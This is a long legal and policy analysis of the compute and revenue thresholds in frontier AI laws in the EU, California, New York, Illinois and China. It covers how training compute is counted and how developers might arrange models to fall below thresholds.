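# Compute, revenue and public-service triggers in frontier AI law and the room they leave for regulatory arbitrage

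## The laws, their triggers and what regulatory arbitrage means

Frontier AI laws can require developers of the most capable AI models to assess a model's dangers, publish the results and report serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2024, and China has regulated generative AI services since 2023. Each law has a trigger, the fact that brings a developer, a model or a service under it. The triggers differ enough that one law can cover a model that another does not.

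OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table by the research group Epoch AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the developer's resulting duties, which are to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 operations, nearly five times GPT-4's total. A company that released a new model of GPT-4's size in both places today would take on all of the European duties and have none in California for that model. SB 53 would encourage the company to report a serious safety incident but not require it to, according to the statute's text in AGORA, an archive of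 AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A developer might use the space between the two lines for regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a model, company or service so that a lighter rule, or none, applies while the activity stays much the same. The term was used earlier in banking, where a bank might move loans into a separate company to escape a capital rule while still bearing their risk.

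### What the laws measure

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, and training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s, and reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000.

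Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated the cost of training a model at each threshold. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips that each perform about 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour. Under these assumptions, 10^25 operations take 3.47 million chip-hours and cost about $7 million, and 10^26 operations cost about $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raised his estimates to roughly $10 million and $104 million. These figures use 2024 prices and cover only computing, but they show roughly who is near each threshold.

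Compute alone triggers none of the duties in Europe or the American states, because the model must also be general. SB 53 applies to foundation models, which it defines as AI models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word.

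The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The term largely overlaps with SB 53's "foundation model", and a system that only predicted protein structures would probably fall outside both, however much compute it used. The laws differ more in the legal effect of their compute thresholds. Under the Act's *Article 51*, a model that passes 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and can contest the classification in the same filing. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic-risk model. SB 53 has no process for rebuttal or designation, so its compute test depends only on whether a foundation model exceeds 10^26 operations.

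China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), by contrast, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. AGORA's unofficial translation of the Measures contains no compute or revenue figure.

### The laws side by side

| Law | What the test looks at | Trigger | Duties apply from | Main duties | Source |
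|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), or designation by the Commission | 2 August 2025 | Notification, model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | EU AI Act; Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 53 | Model, then company | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | AGORA; Cooley |
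| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Model, then company | Same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large frontier developers also file an ownership disclosure | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Model, then company | Same two tests | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine |
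| China's Interim Measures | Service | Offer of generative AI to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 | Responsibility for content, lawful training data, labelling, complaint handling; security assessment and algorithm filing for services able to sway opinion or mobilise people | AGORA |

The European duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only a year later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced. Of the three American laws, only SB 53 is in force in December 2026. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate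 risks* (2026) reported. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three state laws as a common template that amounts to a national standard. That description is fair for the triggers, because the main Illinois addition, the audit, falls on companies that the other two states already cover.

China's trigger is whether a service is offered to the public, rather than compute or revenue. The Measures cover a small model behind a public chatbot in Shanghai but not an enormous model that a company uses only internally. California's approach is nearly the reverse, since SB 53 does not cover the chatbot but requires a large frontier developer to assess the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally.

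### Why lawmakers chose compute

Legislatures that want to regulate dangerous models need a way to identify them, ideally before anyone knows what a given model can do. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available tool for this initial screening. More compute lowers a model's error rate along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws, and a lower error rate tends to bring greater capability. A developer can estimate the total compute before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold spares universities and small firms without having to list them.

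Capability tests track danger more closely than compute does, but they are hard to run well and require a trained model. Nobody can count a model's users before its release. These limits support using compute as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, then choosing safeguards based on later evaluation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion. The California and New York laws fit this approach quite well, because crossing 10^26 triggers disclosure and reporting requirements but does not by itself block a release. New York's original act would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendments removed that bar, as Cooley notes.

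The argument against compute thresholds is that training compute tracks danger only loosely, and less closely over time. A threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. Better algorithms have a similar effect across the whole field, contributing the equivalent of a doubling of compute every nine months, according to research reported in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

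It is less clear whether a threshold should rise or fall in response. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since the same capability now needs fewer operations, but also a reason to raise it, because cheaper training brings less wealthy developers above a threshold meant to exempt them. Clark predicted in 2024 that a threshold of 10^25 would cover far more companies than European lawmakers expected, and Epoch AI has since counted over 30 models of that scale in *Data on AI Models*. The number of models above the higher threshold of 10^26 is also growing. The first that Epoch AI estimated to be above it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and it extrapolated the trend to about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

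### Where 10^26 came from

The American figure was first set as an interim threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies to tell the federal government about their work on powerful "dual-use" foundation models, those with both civilian and military or criminal uses. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting rule would cover. Until then, the rule would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The provision gives no derivation for either number. In 2024 Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* reported no known model above 10^26, so the drafters had in effect set the threshold just above the largest systems of their day.

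President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's legislature had already used the order's compute threshold in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53, a less strict law that California enacted in September 2025, repeats the order's wording on computing power unchanged in its definition of a frontier model, and New York and Illinois followed. The state laws left out the order's separate biological threshold and its provision for a federal official to replace the interim figure with a considered one.

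The federal government has not replaced the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a federal order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without naming a compute figure, and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency. Three states therefore base their laws on a number that was meant to be temporary.

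### Intended gaps, accidental gaps and arbitrage

People tend to use "loophole" for three different things: gaps in a law that the legislature chose to leave, gaps that nobody chose, and a developer's exploitation of either.

California deliberately left the gap that the model of GPT-4's size falls into. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. One can still think this a bad trade-off. New York's exemption for academic research at its accredited universities is also deliberate, as is the clause in China's Measures that leaves out organisations that develop generative AI without offering it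 to the public.

Accidental gaps are harder to prove, since legislatures rarely record what they failed to consider. The clearest candidate comes from algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, and that pace has held since October 2023, then by December 2026 a developer could get with about 5 × 10^24 operations what once took 10^26. A model as strong as those Executive Order 14110 targeted would then fall below even the European line. The calculation is crude and the doubling rate is an estimate from earlier years, so the exact figure is unreliable, but there is little doubt that the compute needed is falling. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento foresaw the problem and provided for reviews of their definitions, so the gap lasts only until they update them. The tenfold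 difference between the European and American lines is another candidate, because each side picked its own number and no legislature decided that the ratio should be ten.

Whether a developer has engaged in regulatory arbitrage depends on its purpose. Suppose two companies each finish a model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, one because it ran out of money and the other because it cut a planned run of 1.2 × 10^26 to avoid SB 53. Neither has broken the law, and their models may be equally capable, but only the second company has engaged in arbitrage. An outsider who saw only the compute totals could not tell them apart.

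Heim and Koessler doubt that such a move gains much. For a given architecture and training method, less compute generally means a less capable and therefore less risky model, so a developer who trains below the threshold gives up some of the capability the threshold is meant to cover. If so, the activity has changed too much for the move to count as arbitrage. This argument is stronger the further the developer's planned compute is above the threshold. A developer that planned for 5 × 10^26 operations would have to give up four fifths of its compute to stay below the threshold, and would get a clearly weaker model. The company in the example gave up one fifth, which about three months of algorithmic progress would offset if algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months.

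## How training compute is counted against 10^25 and 10^26

A developer that wants to stop at 9.6 × 10^25 operations has to know its total fairly precisely. It has to estimate that total from the model's design or from the records of its chips, and then decide which operations the law includes. Deciding what to include is harder. California's statute addresses this in one sentence, and the European Commission does so in a few pages of non-binding guidance.

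### Two ways to estimate the total

A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training runs the model forward to make a prediction and then backward to work out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore use this estimate:

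C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but less than a fifth of the American one. The model passes 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens and would need about 167 trillion to reach 10^26. The largest data set among the sample models in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has 36 trillion tokens, so a developer aiming for 10^26 would probably enlarge the model as well. With 400 billion active parameters, 42 trillion tokens would be enough.

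N counts active parameters because some models use only part of their network at a time. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through a few of them. If the model in the example had a trillion parameters but used only 100 billion for each token, its training compute would still be 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 1.8 × 10^26, above both thresholds, but most of those operations would never have been performed. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For neural networks in general, the Commission multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which should amount to counting active parameters.

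The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in the attention layers, where the amount grows with the length of the text the model processes at once. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation.

The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

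Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other's results. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10,000 of them running for 53 days at 40% utilisation perform 1.8 × 10^25 operations, as many as were used to train the example model. An error in the utilisation figure changes the total by the same proportion. At 50%, the same chips would have performed 2.3 × 10^25 operations over the 53 days.

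Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. That gap makes no legal difference to a model at 1.8 × 10^25, but it could decide the status of a model near a threshold. Suppose the formula gives a developer 8.0 × 10^25 and its chip records give 1.4 times as much, or 1.1 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues would require the developer to report both figures and would apply the threshold to their geometric mean, 9.5 × 10^25. The European Commission instead lets providers choose any method, and neither the California nor the New York statute specifies one.

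The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's operations per second, so a developer has to use the peak speed for the number format it trained in. The American statutes count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point ones. This difference matters little as long as developers train mostly in floating-point arithmetic, but a model trained mostly with integers could be above the American threshold and have a much lower European total.

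### What each law includes

The binding provision, Article 51 of the EU AI Act, refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this wording and the 10^25 figure, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Recital 111, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation, adds that the total covers methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

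The Commission's guidelines turn the recital into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that counts differently takes a risk.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the count of training compute to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The New York State Senate adopted the same wording.

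| Compute spent on | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a broad data set | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Unclear |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Unclear |
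| Exploratory experiments and abandoned runs | Does not count if only the staff learned from it | Probably does not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Does not count | Probably does not count |
| Training a separate reward model to score answers | Does not count | Unclear |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. Generating the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each training move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A law that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of that compute. The Commission's general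 rule also counts the compute used to generate attempts, and the phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning in the American statutes is most naturally read to include it too.

The share of compute used in these later stages affects which models cross a threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning added about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model after pre-training. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the proportions may well have changed. If a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and that is 80% of the total, the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model in California.

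Compute spent on failed runs mostly doesn't count toward the thresholds. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which covers exploratory research and synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards. The American phrase "original training run" also seems to mean the run that produced the model, not earlier attempts. The 50% that Clark added to his cost estimates for bugs and failed runs would therefore raise a developer's bill much more than its counted compute. But if a run crashes and resumes from a saved copy, the operations that produced that copy still contribute to the model and should count.

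Each exclusion makes the hardware method harder to use, because chip records cover everything the chips did and cannot always separate two jobs that ran on the same chip. A provider that wants to leave out the compute for its evaluations or its reward model may have to run them on separate chips or estimate their share. For this reason, Erben and colleagues advise regulators against excluding particular techniques. The Commission excluded several anyway. I think its exclusion of safety testing is hard to fault, since a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

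The European total can also keep growing after a model's release. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main pre-training run as development of the same model, and expects the provider to track compute throughout the model's life. Under that approach, a model released at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the 10^25 threshold if its developer later used another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning. A provider could argue that the count stops at release, because Recital 111 mentions only methods used before deployment. Compute that a different company adds falls under a separate one-third rule.

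### How synthetic data can move a model across a line

Synthetic data is material that a model produces and a developer then uses for training. If the data is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the compute used in the forward passes that generated it, including for samples the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public material.

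A model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take 9.0 × 10^24 operations to train, just below the European line. Suppose one trillion of those tokens are synthetic, produced by a larger model with 200 billion active parameters, and the developer kept one in every five tokens it generated. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so the larger model used 4 × 10^11 operations per token, or 2.0 × 10^24 for the five trillion tokens it generated.

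| Treatment of the synthetic data | Operations added | Total | Position against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count nothing, as for public data | 0 | 9.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Count only the tokens kept | 4 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 | Below |
| Count every token generated, as for private data | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Above |

The model is identical in all three rows, and in this example only the compute used for discarded samples puts it over the threshold. Oddly, the exception for public data, at least as worded, would also let a developer that published the data set leave out the compute used to produce it, even though the model had learned exactly the same things.

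The same problem arises at the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens takes 9.0 × 10^25 operations. If a 500-billion-parameter model generated 20 trillion tokens to supply part of that data, it used another 2.0 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 covers the model only if generating the data counts as part of the computing power used to train it.

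The narrower reading of SB 53 seems more natural to me, because the statute lists things a developer does to a model, and preparing a data set is not one of them. But "shall include" need not introduce a complete list. The narrower reading also has a strange result, because the operations a model uses to write a million solutions count if it writes them during reinforcement learning but might not if it writes them to a file for later training.

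Erben and colleagues recommend leaving all reusable synthetic data out of the compute count, though they acknowledge that recital 111 names it. They would count an operation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating a general data set does neither, and a developer can reuse the data for many models. They also point out that developers can buy synthetic data or collect it from models whose details are secret. UltraFeedback, a public data set of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed.

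These are good practical objections, and the Commission's exception for public data partly answers them. But if the count left out all synthetic data, developers could move a growing share of the work that makes a model capable from the training run to data preparation. The legal total would then reflect less and less of the effort behind the model.

### The permitted error and the duty to notify

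The Commission expects a European provider to estimate its cumulative compute before the main pre-training run begins, since by then it has planned the run and reserved the chips. An estimate above 10^25 starts the two-week period for notification. The developer of the 100-billion-parameter model would therefore have to notify the Commission by about the end of the second week of its 53-day run.

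The notification contains the estimate to two significant figures and a description of the method, including any approximations. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold sends no notification, but the Commission expects it to keep monitoring its compute and to notify if the forecast changes.

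The estimate should be accurate to within 30% of the figure reported, in the provider's best judgement. For the example model, a reported 1.8 × 10^25 allows for a true total between about 1.3 and 2.3 × 10^25, all of which is above the 10^25 threshold. An estimate of 8.0 × 10^24 is below the threshold, but the true total could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves some doubt about whether the model exceeds the threshold. The margin sets how accurate an estimate has to be and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A provider that later finds its true total above 10^25 still has to notify.

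Erben and colleagues compared six possible moments for notification, ranging from infrastructure planning, up to a year before training, to the end of the run. They preferred the moment when the developer commits its chips, usually within the last two weeks before training, because estimates made much earlier are very uncertain and notification at the end comes too late for prevention. Nobody can test the model at that point, so they also proposed further filings once training is complete and once the model is final. Their preferred moment assumes a distinct training run with a clear start, which a developer that updates one model continuously may never have.

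SB 53 sets no margin of error and does not require a developer to notify the state that it has crossed 10^26. A developer is covered once it has begun training a model with the intention of using that much compute, but the first public sign may be the transparency report at release. That report must include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but need not include its training compute. New York's ownership disclosure need not include a compute figure either, although the responsible office can ask for further information.

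### Who can check the figure

The Commission's AI Office has the best access to the information needed to check a compute total. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and supply it on request, and Erben and colleagues note that it covers the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed. The office could recalculate the total separately from the model's design, the hardware and the energy use, and ask for an explanation if the results differ widely.

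Such comparisons can catch mistakes and careless reports, but they are unlikely to expose deliberate lying, because the provider supplies all the inputs. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a discrepancy of that size is weak evidence of a false report. That margin is tolerable for a model at 5 × 10^25, which would exceed the 10^25 threshold even if the true figure were half as large, but a model that its developer puts at 9 × 10^24 could fall on either side.

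The Act exempts providers of open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model carries systemic risk, according to the text in Eduverse. A provider that believes its open-source model is below 10^25 therefore has no standing duty to keep the documents that would help prove it. The Commission can still request information and can adopt detailed rules for measuring and calculating compute, which would make providers' figures easier to compare.

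Evidence from outside the developer would be more reliable. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill for them. But Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act gives regulators clear authority to demand these records, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They also suggest estimating compute from a model's test scores and investigating models that perform much better than their reported compute would predict. However, an unusually good score might only mean that the developer found a better method.

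American regulators have less information, since they do not routinely receive compute figures. Someone on the training team would know the total, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations. California's legislature seems to have recognised the problem. The bill's text in AGORA requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. New York's office could act sooner, because the New York State Senate gave it the power to make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Until either state acts, the public will depend largely on outside estimates such as Epoch AI's, which are likely to be least conclusive for models close to the threshold.

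### Compute spent on running the model

None of these laws counts inference compute, the operations a released model performs when people use it. The omission mattered less when a model gave one quick answer to each question and its ability depended mainly on its training. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, an early example from 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A developer or user can also have a model produce many answers and pick the best, or search through possible solutions step by step. All of these methods can improve results without changing the model's parameters.

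The model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take 10^16. Choosing the best of 100 such attempts takes 10^18, ten thousand times as much as the short answer. None of this changes the model's legal total of 1.8 × 10^25. A billion answers with 50,000 tokens of reasoning each would use 10^25 operations, as much as the European threshold, but they would count only if the developer later trained a model on them.

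The thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer queries, which weakens the link between them and what models can do. A smaller model that reasons at length may match a larger one that answers at once, even if only the larger one is above the threshold. A model can also become more capable after release if its developer gives it more time to reason, and this triggers no new count. Test scores also become a less reliable way to estimate training compute, because a model that reasons for longer may look as though it was trained with more compute than it was.

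Erben and colleagues reply that these methods fall outside a threshold aimed at the developer because companies further down the chain adopt them. I find this the weakest part of their defence. The developer of a reasoning model trains it to reason at length and often runs it for customers, so it largely decides how much inference compute the model uses. Erben and colleagues concede that combining training and inference compute in one threshold might be useful in some contexts.

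A better defence of counting training compute is that a first filter has to work before release, when nobody knows how much compute users will devote to inference. The benefit of long reasoning also depends on training, because it helps a model that is already capable, and Erben and colleagues argue that extensive pre-training still seems to provide the foundation for later gains. If so, training compute still identifies many of the models that would be most dangerous with a large inference budget, even though it is now a less precise measure of their capability. Regulators can deal with the rest during evaluation by testing a model with as much reasoning time as its users will have.

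The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued more broadly in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability had become too unpredictable to regulate by, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues reply that the Commission can use its power of designation to cover smaller models that the threshold misses. They accept that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing the same base models and greatly improved them with later training that used little compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025.

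California has no equivalent of designation, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations that reaches the level of a frontier model through reasoning stays outside SB 53 until the legislature changes the definition. The case for compute as a first filter is therefore considerably stronger for the European threshold than for California's, which has no second filter to catch the models it misses.

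## Models modified or distilled from other models

Many businesses in the European Union do not develop their own general-purpose models, as a Commission spokesperson pointed out in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A company can instead adapt a model that another developer has trained, often by fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller and more specialised data set. Open-weight models make this easy because anyone can download their parameters. The finished model's compute then comes from two companies, so a law with a compute trigger has to specify whether the first company's compute counts towards the second company's total. The European Commission has a numerical rule for this, while the American statutes have one ambiguous sentence.

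### The European one-third rule

The AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's unmodified model is normally not the model's provider. It becomes the provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company brings its product there anyway. Under the Act's preamble, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider.

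In its guidelines, the European Commission draws on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission therefore treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

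If the original model is a systemic-risk model, the baseline is its cumulative training compute, including compute used to generate private synthetic data. Otherwise, the baseline is only the compute that directly updated the original model's parameters.

The Commission chose a ratio because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a given data set takes 50 times as much compute for a model with 400 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover fairly light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. If the model's size stays the same, using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as much data. For the example model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, a modifier would have to use 6 × 10^24 operations to reach the threshold, which means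 training on about 10 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens of customer-service conversations would use 6 × 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission replaces the baseline with a legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the test becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose. These substitutes are usually stricter than the real ratio. If the original model used 6 × 10^25, a modifier that knows the figure can add up to 2 × 10^25, six times as much as one that doesn't. This gives modifiers a reason to ask for the figure, and original developers a reason to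 publish it if they want others to build on their models.

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for such models. The Commission's reason is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the risk.

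The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the test. For example, Erben and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 came after pre-training, which would mean the later stages used a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's base model would then have stayed below the one-third threshold, even though the work turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that the capabilities had changed significantly.

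The rule also lets a modified model cross the 10^25 threshold without the Commission presuming that the modifier is a provider. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24. When a developer reuses a model's parameters, the Commission counts the compute that produced them, so the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the addition is only 22% of the original compute, too little for the presumption to apply, and the original provider did not make the change. This can happen only when the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, and the Commission can still rely on its broader test of significant change.

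It can also be unclear who made a modification. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the parameters. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and it says control of the parameters may be an important factor.

### California's "preceding foundation model"

SB 53's counting rule, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, covers "the original training run" and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether "the original training run" means only a run by the same developer or the run that produced the preceding model, whoever carried it out.

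Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a frontier model's compute as cumulative across initial training and later modifications. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, also says that the statute seems to require a fine-tuner to include the base model's pre-training. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the law passed, concluded instead that companies fine-tuning someone else's model have no duties. It relied on the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A reader objected in a comment that the frontier model definition includes the original training run, and asked why a fine-tuner would not have to count it.

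Both readings have support in the text because the statute defines the model and the developer separately. The definition of a frontier model depends on how much compute went into the model and does not specify who supplied it. The definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute one person has used, but it measures that amount against the specifications for a frontier model, which include the original run. A model could therefore be a frontier model even though neither company that trained it was a frontier developer.

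New York and Illinois copied the wording, so they have the same problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. Cooley recommends that companies that fine-tune, retrain or materially modify frontier models check whether the law covers them.

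California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model once the fine-tuning used 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 has no comparable figure.

### One model, two developers

Developer A trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and releases it in the EU and California. Developer B, an unrelated company, trains it further with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the result in both places.

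| Law and reading | What the law compares | Position of B |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Commission's guidelines | B's 5 × 10^25 with 2 × 10^25, a third of A's compute | Presumed provider of a systemic-risk model |
| California, if A's compute counts for both the model and B | 1.1 × 10^26 with 10^26 | Frontier developer |
| California, if A's compute counts for the model but not for B | 1.1 × 10^26 for the model and 5 × 10^25 for B, each with 10^26 | Not a frontier developer, although the model is a frontier model |
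| California, if A's compute does not count | 5 × 10^25 with 10^26 | Not a frontier developer, and the model is not a frontier model |

B used 83% as much compute as the original model, so under the European rules it fairly clearly takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new model. A already had those duties for its base model. B would also meet the test if it didn't know A's compute, since 5 × 10^25 is 15 times the substitute figure of 3.3 × 10^24.

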